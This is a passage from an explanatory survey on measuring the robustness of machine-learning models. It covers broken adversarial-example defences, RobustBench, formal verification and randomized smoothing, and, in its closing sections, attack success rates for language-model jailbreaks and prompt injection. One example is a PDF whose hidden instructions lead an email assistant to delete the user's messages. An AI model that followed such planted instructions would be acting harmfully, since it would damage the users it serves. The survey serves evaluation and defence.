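Upper bounds on robustness are also still falling, especially for less familiar threat models, such as one that lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) compares a new attack of this type with an earlier ensemble of attacks in 18 main settings. The new attack was significantly stronger in eight and about equal in nine.

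### How published defences failed

AutoAttack followed several years in which researchers published defences that others quickly broke. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces this cycle to early work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, but the input changes that fool the model still existed. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

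Athalye and colleagues found three causes. The simplest is that part of the network has no useful gradient. A defence based on thermometer encoding turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale became six ones and four zeros. A tiny change in colour usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero. When they calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation of the encoding, the accuracy of the strongest version fell from 80% to 30%, lower than the same kind of training achieved without the encoding.

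Randomness can also hide the gradient. Another defence resized each picture by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it, so a change that fooled the model once might fail the next time. Its developers had considered an attack over many random versions of a picture computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over such versions and reduced the accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

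The remaining cause is a very long computation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. PixelDefend used an image-generating model to change each picture slightly towards a more typical one before classification. Its reported accuracy of 46% fell to 9% when the attackers approximated the gradient of that step.

Carlini and colleagues published their guidance on evaluation in 2019, partly in response to failures like these. They asked developers to try as hard as possible to break their own defences. Running existing attacks with default settings was not enough, because other researchers had tuned those attacks against earlier defences. Developers also needed an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence being tested. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), their checklist also includes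 using a diverse set of attacks and checking that each one has run for long enough.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences had an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers then picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke every one. Many of the developers had reused an adaptive attack from an older defence without working out how to change it for their own. The researchers' attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers.

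Tramèr and colleagues chose these thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show that every defence of the period was broken. But they chose them before they knew the outcomes, and expert reviewers had accepted all thirteen papers. An adaptive test by the developer is weak evidence if nobody else has tried to break the defence.

Two of the thirteen are also among the 49 models without random choices that Croce and Hein tested with AutoAttack. One is k-winners-take-all, a network that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers intended small changes in the picture to make the output jump, which leaves an attacker without a usable gradient. FAB found no harmful changes, but the Square attack cut the accuracy to 20.44%, and the full set of attacks cut it to 18.50%. The other defence changed the loss used to train the network.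 Its accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the rescaling-proof one.

| Defence | Test pictures | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after re-testing | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
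| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 18.5% | Croce and Hein |
| Changed training loss | CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 0% | Croce and Hein |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% | Croce and Hein |

All six results are for l∞ budgets of about 8/255. Adversarial training, in the last row, lost only three points. The two 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues failed to break were both versions of adversarial training.

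### Warning signs of an overestimate

An assessor who reads a robustness report usually can't design a new attack, but can check whether the existing results make sense. Athalye and colleagues listed five patterns that suggest a broken test:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps. The longer search should do at least as well unless it got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. Full knowledge of the model should help, so the gradients are probably misleading.
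- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always win.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger budget doesn't bring many more successes.

The paper that introduced thermometer encoding had reported one of these signs. Its model was 80% accurate under the paper's white-box attack but only 67% accurate on adversarial examples made with a different model.

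Researchers later began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that this is a mistake, because the signs don't cover every case of obfuscated gradients. They focused on defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had given the same warning about their own list. A report that shows any of the signs still needs more testing.

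Some of these checks now run automatically. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, screens models before the main attacks and checks the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results against a threshold of 0.15. AutoAttack can also flag a result as a possible overestimate. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports, as reassurance, that FAB and Square found nothing on its models beyond what the two PGD variants had found. This evidence is reasonable but limited, because none of the four attacks was designed for those models.

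### Adversarial training and RobustBench

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels of the altered pictures. The aim is to find the network weights, θ, that solve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change that raises the loss most, and developers usually approximate it with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss, except that it uses the altered pictures. The computer alternates between the two for each batch of pictures. This is expensive: Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite an estimate that it takes three to 30 times as long as ordinary training. If the attack used in training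 is weak, the model may learn to resist only that attack. Even a well-trained model may not withstand a different kind of change, such as one measured in another norm.

Adversarial training is the main method behind the top entries on RobustBench, the public ranking by Croce and colleagues. RobustBench tests all models on the same pictures with AutoAttack. It has four rankings for attacks, and it also tests models against common corruptions such as noise and blur. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled the results for the four attack rankings and compared them with the clean accuracy of the best ordinary models:

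| Pictures and budget | Robust models listed | Highest AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 categories. On ImageNet, the most robust model mislabels about one ordinary photograph in five, and an attacker can make it mislabel nearly two in five. The last two columns somewhat overstate how much clean accuracy a model loses by being made robust, because the best ordinary models also use different designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower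 by an average of 7.59 points in the first ranking and 8.52 points on ImageNet.

RobustBench restricts entry because a fixed set of attacks can't reliably test every defence. It excludes models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models that make random choices while classifying, and models that run an optimisation loop for each image. These exclusions roughly match the three causes of obfuscated gradients. They make the benchmark's figures more trustworthy, but a company whose product randomises its inputs can't get a comparable figure from it.

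The restrictions are a compromise in a disagreement about standardised testing. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. The maintainers of RobustBench accept that adaptive tests can't be standardised, but argue that a standard test is accurate for most models that meet the entry rules. They also invite outsiders to attack the listed models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. The second figure can include results from stronger attacks, so it is the tightest upper bound available and the better one to cite.

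The highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 75.28%, belongs to a model from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies the internal features of an already trained network. The model's reported accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, a weaker test, was about three points higher, at 78.21%. Yet *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, lists a different model in first place, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71%. That order would make sense if the leaderboard ranks models by best known accuracy and a stronger attack has lowered the MeanSparse figure. A buyer should therefore not assume that the model with the highest AutoAttack score is the most robust.

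Higher scores than those on RobustBench may also exist. When Bunzel wrote in July 2026, the newest model listed there was from 2024. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on about a billion images and reported 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, nearly nine points above the best listed score. On CIFAR-10, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% with a vision transformer, a type of network that researchers had considered unsuitable for such small datasets.

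### Why 100% is the wrong target

The model that scored 73.71%, a record at the time by about three points, came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Bartoldson and colleagues also wanted to know why progress on such a simple set of pictures was so slow, and whether larger models and more data would eventually bring the figure to 100%.

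They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on as many as 100 million artificial pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. For artificial pictures of perfect quality, one version of it reads

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss under attack, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they become. Converted into accuracy, the formula levels off at about 90%. Even reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time.

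These are long extrapolations from models with around 70% accuracy, and they describe one family of networks trained with one method. A more efficient method could change the compute needed, and perhaps the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore looked for a separate explanation of the missing 10% and found one in the images themselves.

Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can read images, then tried to classify those 2,629 altered pictures. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because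 the attack had made the picture look like another animal or vehicle.

Assuming the three people would have correctly labelled the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling in the formula. The same people did about 25 points better on the unaltered versions, so the small size of CIFAR-10 pictures was not the main difficulty. The study was small, and its participants were not typical of the public. The attack was also aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might have fooled them more often.

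An attack with a budget of 8/255 apparently changes the true label of about 7% of the test pictures, although the researchers who chose that budget expected it to change none. To score 100%, a classifier would have to label a picture "horse" even after the attack had changed it so much that people no longer saw a horse. A rule that required 100% on this test would therefore reward some wrong answers. The guarantee for handwritten digits had a similar problem, because it held even after a 3 had become a 5.

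Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid pictures from the test. Their model's accuracy then rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%. A target close to 100% makes more sense on the cleaned set, but people would have to repeat the check for each model, because an attack alters the pictures differently for each one. Invalid pictures also don't explain most of the model's failures, since 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures it got wrong (about 72%) were still valid.

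## Measuring robustness by proof

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the model's output for a given input. A failed attack does not prove this, because a harmful change may still exist. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate. All of these inputs are robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound.

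Suppose a tester certifies 450 pictures out of 1,000, and a set of attacks leaves 700 with their correct labels, including those 450. Robust accuracy on the 1,000 pictures is then between 45% and 70%. For the 250 pictures that survived the attacks but weren't certified, the tester has neither a proof of robustness nor a change that causes an error. A better proof method could raise the lower figure, and a better attack could reduce the upper one, without any change to the model. A buyer who sees only one figure can't tell how many pictures are undecided.

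### Interval bounds

Verifiers, the programs that search for proofs, work with ranges of values instead of individual altered pictures. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer, up to the output.

A network with two inputs and two units is enough to show the method and its weakness:

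y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. The network labels an input "positive" if y exceeds 0.7. At the input (1, 0.5), the two units give 1.5 and 0.5, so y is 1.0 and the label is "positive". With an l∞ budget of 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The first input can lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, and the second from 0.4 to 0.6.
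2. The sum x₁ + x₂ therefore lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. All these values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. The output y is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6.

Since 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.7, the method can't certify the input, even though the label is safe. Both units stay positive throughout the region, so y simplifies to (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which never falls below 0.8. The interval method gives only 0.6 because it treats the two units as independent. The first unit reaches 1.3 only when x₁ is 0.9, and the second reaches 0.7 only when x₁ is 1.1, so the two can't happen together. In a deep network, such errors can grow from layer to layer.

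A verification method is *sound* if it never certifies an input that has a harmful change. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it either certifies each input or finds a harmful change to it. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete, so its failure to certify an input is not evidence that the model is weak.

### Complete verification

Complete verifiers usually close the gap by branch and bound, splitting an unresolved problem into smaller ones. In the example, the verifier can cut the range of x₁ in half. This raises the lower bound on y to 0.7 in each half, which still doesn't exceed the threshold. Cutting each half again raises the bound to 0.75 in each quarter, which does. The four quarters cover the whole region, so these bounds certify the input.

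An image has too many colour values for this kind of cutting, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on the units of the network instead. A unit whose input is always positive passes it on unchanged, and one whose input is always negative outputs zero. If the input could have either sign, the verifier can treat the two cases separately. In the worst case, each such unit doubles the number of cases, so 30 of them give more than a billion.

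Better bounds avoid much of this splitting. Linear bound propagation carries formulas through the network instead of ranges. In the example, x₁ cancels out of the formula, so the verifier gets the exact minimum of 0.8 without splitting. If a unit's input can be either positive or negative, the verifier encloses the ReLU curve between straight lines. This loosens the bound, and the verifier splits the unit only if the bound is too loose to settle the question.

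### What verifiers can prove today

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams competed with thirteen tools on 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute and a time limit. A correct answer adds 10 points to a tool's score, and a wrong answer subtracts 150.

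The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

The overall success rate depends heavily on the choice of problems. α,β-CROWN's results vary a lot between benchmarks:

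| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
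| ImageNet photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet-16 is large, but in some of its problems the attacker may change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny and the budget is only 1/255, but their attention layers are hard to bound. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign problems, which use simplified networks whose weights are mostly plus or minus one. The shares in the table are not certified accuracies, because several benchmarks exclude problems that a simple method could already solve.

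Ladner and colleagues do give certified accuracies for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for the competition. Kaulen used certified training, in which the developer computes interval bounds during training and rewards the network for keeping them tight. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and the wide version has more units in each layer. Kaulen then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures per network. Adding the undecided pictures to the certified ones gives the upper end of the range for robust accuracy:

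| Pictures and l∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
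| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At a budget of 2/255, CNN-7 has the higher certified accuracy, but the two networks' ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust. Its lower score may only mean that it is harder to verify. The 2,994 undecided pictures across all six networks took nearly 35 days of computing time if the verifier handled them one at a time.

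At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 35.49%, while the highest AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench is 75.28%. These figures come from different networks, so they aren't lower and upper bounds for the same model, but they show how much accuracy a developer currently gives up to obtain proofs. The RobustBench model labels 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly. CNN-7, the certified network, labels only 57.19% correctly, which is too inaccurate to use in a sign reader.

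Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked incorrect. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. These counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, but only a false proof would make a model look safer than it is. Some benchmarks are designed to catch such mistakes. One hides harmful changes that ordinary attacks rarely find, and another turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks.

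Without such checks, a false proof can go unnoticed. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. That may be real progress, but a program that answered "proved" every time would have received the same score. The benchmark's creators had removed nearly all the problems with known harmful changes, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

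Rounding is another source of error. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network may behave slightly differently from its mathematical description. This matters when an output is very close to the threshold. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that users do not have to trust the verifier.

### Randomized smoothing

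Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it avoids the problem of bounding every unit. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, trace its guarantee for images to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who showed in 2019 how to derive one from a classifier's behaviour under random noise. The procedure is:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every colour value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma).
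2. Classify each copy and count the labels.
3. Use the most common label as the answer. This voting procedure is the *smoothed classifier*.
4. From the counts, calculate a cautious low estimate, pA, of the winning label's probability and a cautious high estimate, pB, of the runner-up's.
5. If pA is no greater than pB, give no answer. Otherwise, calculate the certified radius R.

The radius is

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

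where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two points are about 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No change with an l2 size below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's label.

The guarantee works because changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote shares can't change much. In the example, a change of size 0.3 can reduce the winner's share from 90% to about 75% at worst. The share can't fall to 50%, where the other label may win, unless the change is at least 0.64.

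A radius of 0.64 covers the usual l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. But if an attacker shifts all 3,072 colour values a little, the guarantee holds only for shifts of up to about 3/255 per value, well short of the usual l∞ budget of 8/255.

The guarantee is also statistical. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the winning label, the true probability could be below 0.9. To keep the risk of an overestimate to one in a thousand, the tester has to use a pA of about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.56. Using more copies brings the estimate closer to the true value but takes more computing time.

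Finally, the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a provider who certifies that version but sells the original network has proved nothing about the product's robustness. The smoothed version has to run the network many times for every picture, which may be too slow for a car. Stronger noise can give a larger certified radius, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise.

### Certificates for language models

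Cheng and colleagues hide random parts of a user's request, because a tester can't add a little noise to words. They divide the request into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and give the model many copies with different tokens visible. Each response counts as a vote on whether to refuse, and the certified radius is the number of tokens that an attacker can replace without changing the result.

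For example, suppose a request has ten tokens and each copy shows two of them. If the attacker replaces one token, it appears in 20% of the copies and can change at most that share of the votes. If 75% of the copies led to a refusal before the change, at least 55% still do. Showing more tokens gives the model more information about the request but also puts the altered token in more copies. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained their model to judge requests from fragments.

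Their published formula, however, is too lenient. If q is the share of copies without an altered token, the vote is safe when pA − pB exceeds 2(1 − q). Cheng and colleagues require only that it exceed 1 − 2q. If each copy shows five of the ten tokens, one altered token appears in half of the copies. The published formula then certifies any majority, even though the attacker could cut a 60% vote for refusal to 10%. An assessor who receives a certificate needs to check the theorem behind it as well as the test results.

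Conversations pose a further problem because an attacker can try again at every turn. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a guarantee weakens as a result. If a model is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of staying safe in each turn, the guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout the conversation falls to 60% after ten turns and 8% after fifty. It stays above 90% for only two turns.

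Liu and colleagues obtain better bounds by assuming that a conversation well within safe territory tends to stay there. In experiments on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they estimated the strength of this tendency by sampling. The proof requires this tendency to hold in every safe state, which sampling can't establish, so the resulting figures are closer to estimates than to certificates. The formal guarantee also covers only small edits, such as five changed characters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover Crescendo, an attack that leads the model towards a forbidden answer over several turns. In experiments, the models were safe more often than the bounds required, even under Crescendo.

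Other researchers have tried to bound the network itself. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies such a method to GPT-2 to test whether the model's choice of next token can change. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and, with 124 million parameters, is far smaller than today's leading models. At a budget of 0.002, the method certified 54% of the samples, but some of its certificates were unsound. The researchers then widened its safety margin, which removed the unsound results they had detected and lowered the share to 40%. Choosing the margin this way doesn't prove that the remaining certificates are sound.

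A more practical approach is to certify a small filter in front of a large model. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses filters with about 4,000 parameters for tasks such as detecting when a user is asking if the chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier must then prove or refute that the filter gives the right answer throughout a box of values that contains many rewordings of the sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and refuting 662. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

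### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

*Artificial intelligence (AI)* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023), an international standard, describes how to assess neural networks with formal methods, which are techniques of mathematical proof. The assessor describes the system and states the requirement in mathematical terms, then applies a method that gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The assessor must first define the domain, which is the set of inputs that the network is supposed to handle. A face-recognition system might need faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, for example. The standard then offers four kinds of criteria:

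- Stability concerns whether the output stays the same across a domain. It suits classifiers and is the closest to adversarial robustness.
- Sensitivity concerns how much the output varies, and suits networks that predict a quantity.
- Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output most, such as whether a network recognises a car by its wheels. Experts may disagree about the right answer, so the assessor should plan how to resolve disputes.
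- Reachability concerns what happens when the network controls something over many steps, such as whether an aircraft can end up in a collision.

A stability criterion must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property the assessor expects to hold. Anyone using it to compare two networks must give both the same task, domain and objective. These rules would prevent a provider from comparing a certificate at 2/255 with a competitor's at 8/255. The reachability criterion is also useful for the AI Act, because Article 15 applies to whole systems, not only to models.

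ISO/IEC also distinguishes local guarantees from global ones. A local guarantee covers only one test input and those close to it, such as a particular photograph of a car and every rotation of it by up to five degrees. A global guarantee covers every possible input, but it is hard to formulate unless the inputs have a clear meaning, such as the distance between two aircraft.

The standard's stated scope covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, but not how robust a network has to be. It acknowledges problems of scale, and a draft third part covers statistical methods. For *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) collected 886 standards as part of an EU-funded project on safety-critical AI and selected 24029-2 and its companion overview, 24029-1, for detailed study. They list the overview as non-harmonised and optional for the AI Act.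 Following 24029-2 would create a presumption of compliance with the Act only if it became a harmonised standard.

### What a certificate is worth to a regulator

A regulator who accepts an attack-based figure has to expect that it may fall, as it did for nearly all the defences that Croce and Hein re-tested. No later attack within the same threat model can overturn a sound certificate, but an update to the model requires new proofs. The regulator still has to trust the verifier, and could reasonably ask for results from a second tool or for a proof that a separate program can check.

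A certificate gives no assurance outside its threat model, so a proof at 8/255 doesn't cover tape on a stop sign. Verifiers can handle some physical changes, but so far only very small ones. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns the movement of a robot's camera, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof also doesn't guarantee that the required output is correct, as Tramèr and colleagues showed by altering handwritten digits.

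A certified accuracy of 66% means that about two-thirds of similar pictures would get a certificate if someone ran the verifier on them, not that the next picture has one. A product could in principle check each input during use and hand over to a person when the check fails. That is realistic for a small network or a decision that can wait, but not if the check takes minutes and a car has to react at once.

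A general duty to provide certificates would currently exclude the largest models and push other providers towards networks that make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The case for requiring certificates is much stronger for small components with a few meaningful inputs. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, and three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each. The tools found violations in 47 of the problems, which a developer could correct before the system was in use.

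## Measuring language models and agents by attack success rate

Testers of language models choose goals for the attacker, limit the number of attempts, and choose a judge to decide which attempts worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successful. Testers use this approach because text has no natural equivalent of the perturbation budget and a chatbot usually has no single correct output.

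### Goals, attempts and judges

The goals depend on who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and each goal is a request that the developer wants the model to refuse, such as one for help with a phishing website. In a prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in something the model will read, to divert it from its task. The usual targets are agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email programs and payment systems. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online PDF whose hidden instructions lead an email assistant to delete the user's messages.

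A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that refusal doesn't solve prompt injection, because the user's own request is legitimate. The agent should ignore the planted instruction and still complete the user's request. Prompt injection also fits Article 15(5) of the AI Act better than jailbreaking does, because whoever plants an instruction is plainly an unauthorised third party.

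The limit on attempts plays the role of the perturbation budget, since more attempts can only help the attacker. It is a cruder limit, though, because one attacker may write ten messages in a few minutes while another uses days of computing time to produce ten. What the attacker can see also affects the result. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had one Gemini model attack another, Gemini 4 Argon, with up to 150 attempts per goal. The ASR was 0% when Argon's written reasoning was hidden from the attacker and 8% when the attacker could read it.

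The judge may be a person, a list of phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. For agents, it can be a program that checks whether the agent made the payment or deleted the file. Image tests hardly need a judge, because the tester already knows the correct label. In tests of language models, the judge may count a useless reply as a successful attack or miss a harmful one. An ASR is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve only if the judge classifies the replies or actions correctly.

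### One attempt or many

Testers calculate ASR in two ways. The per-attempt rate divides the number of successful attempts by the number of attempts. The per-goal rate counts a goal as achieved if any of its K attempts succeeds:

ASR(K) = (goals with at least one success in K attempts) ÷ (all goals)

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of ten goals, and five of the 100 attempts succeed. The per-attempt ASR is 5%. The per-goal ASR is 10% if all five successes are on the same goal, and 50% if they are on five different goals. A developer could accurately publish either the per-attempt or the per-goal figure as "the attack success rate".

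Repetition can raise the per-goal rate a great deal. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a p = 1% chance of success per attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once rises to about 60% after 90 attempts, although the attack itself has not improved.

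Real attack attempts are rarely independent with equal odds of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an Anthropic model on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

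A likely reason for the gap is that some goals are much harder than others. If attacks always succeed on 5% of the goals and never on the rest, the ASR is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100. If every goal has a 5% chance on each attempt, the ASR is 5% after one attempt and over 99% after 100. A tester who measures only one attempt per goal can't tell these two cases apart. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, much as a robustness curve plots accuracy against the perturbation budget.

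The per-attempt rate is useful when an attacker can target many agents at once. If an attacker emails an instruction to 10,000 agents and the per-attempt rate is 1%, about 100 of them would carry it out. For chatbot jailbreaks, the per-goal rate at a realistic number of attempts is more informative, because the attacker can usually keep asking until an attempt works.

### When two rates are comparable

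Companies and researchers use attack success rates (ASRs) to claim that one model is safer than another or that a defence works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability, which the tester has to define by stating which goals are of interest, what the attacker may do and what counts as success. Two ASRs are then comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and each ASR measures its own probability accurately (*measurement validity*).

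Attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same quantity, however many requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this condition was not met in a 2023 comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta (one whose parameters anyone can download). The newer method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 89%, and the older one, GCG, had a rate of 31%. But the tests of Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising one for the judge, while the tests of GCG collected only one. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

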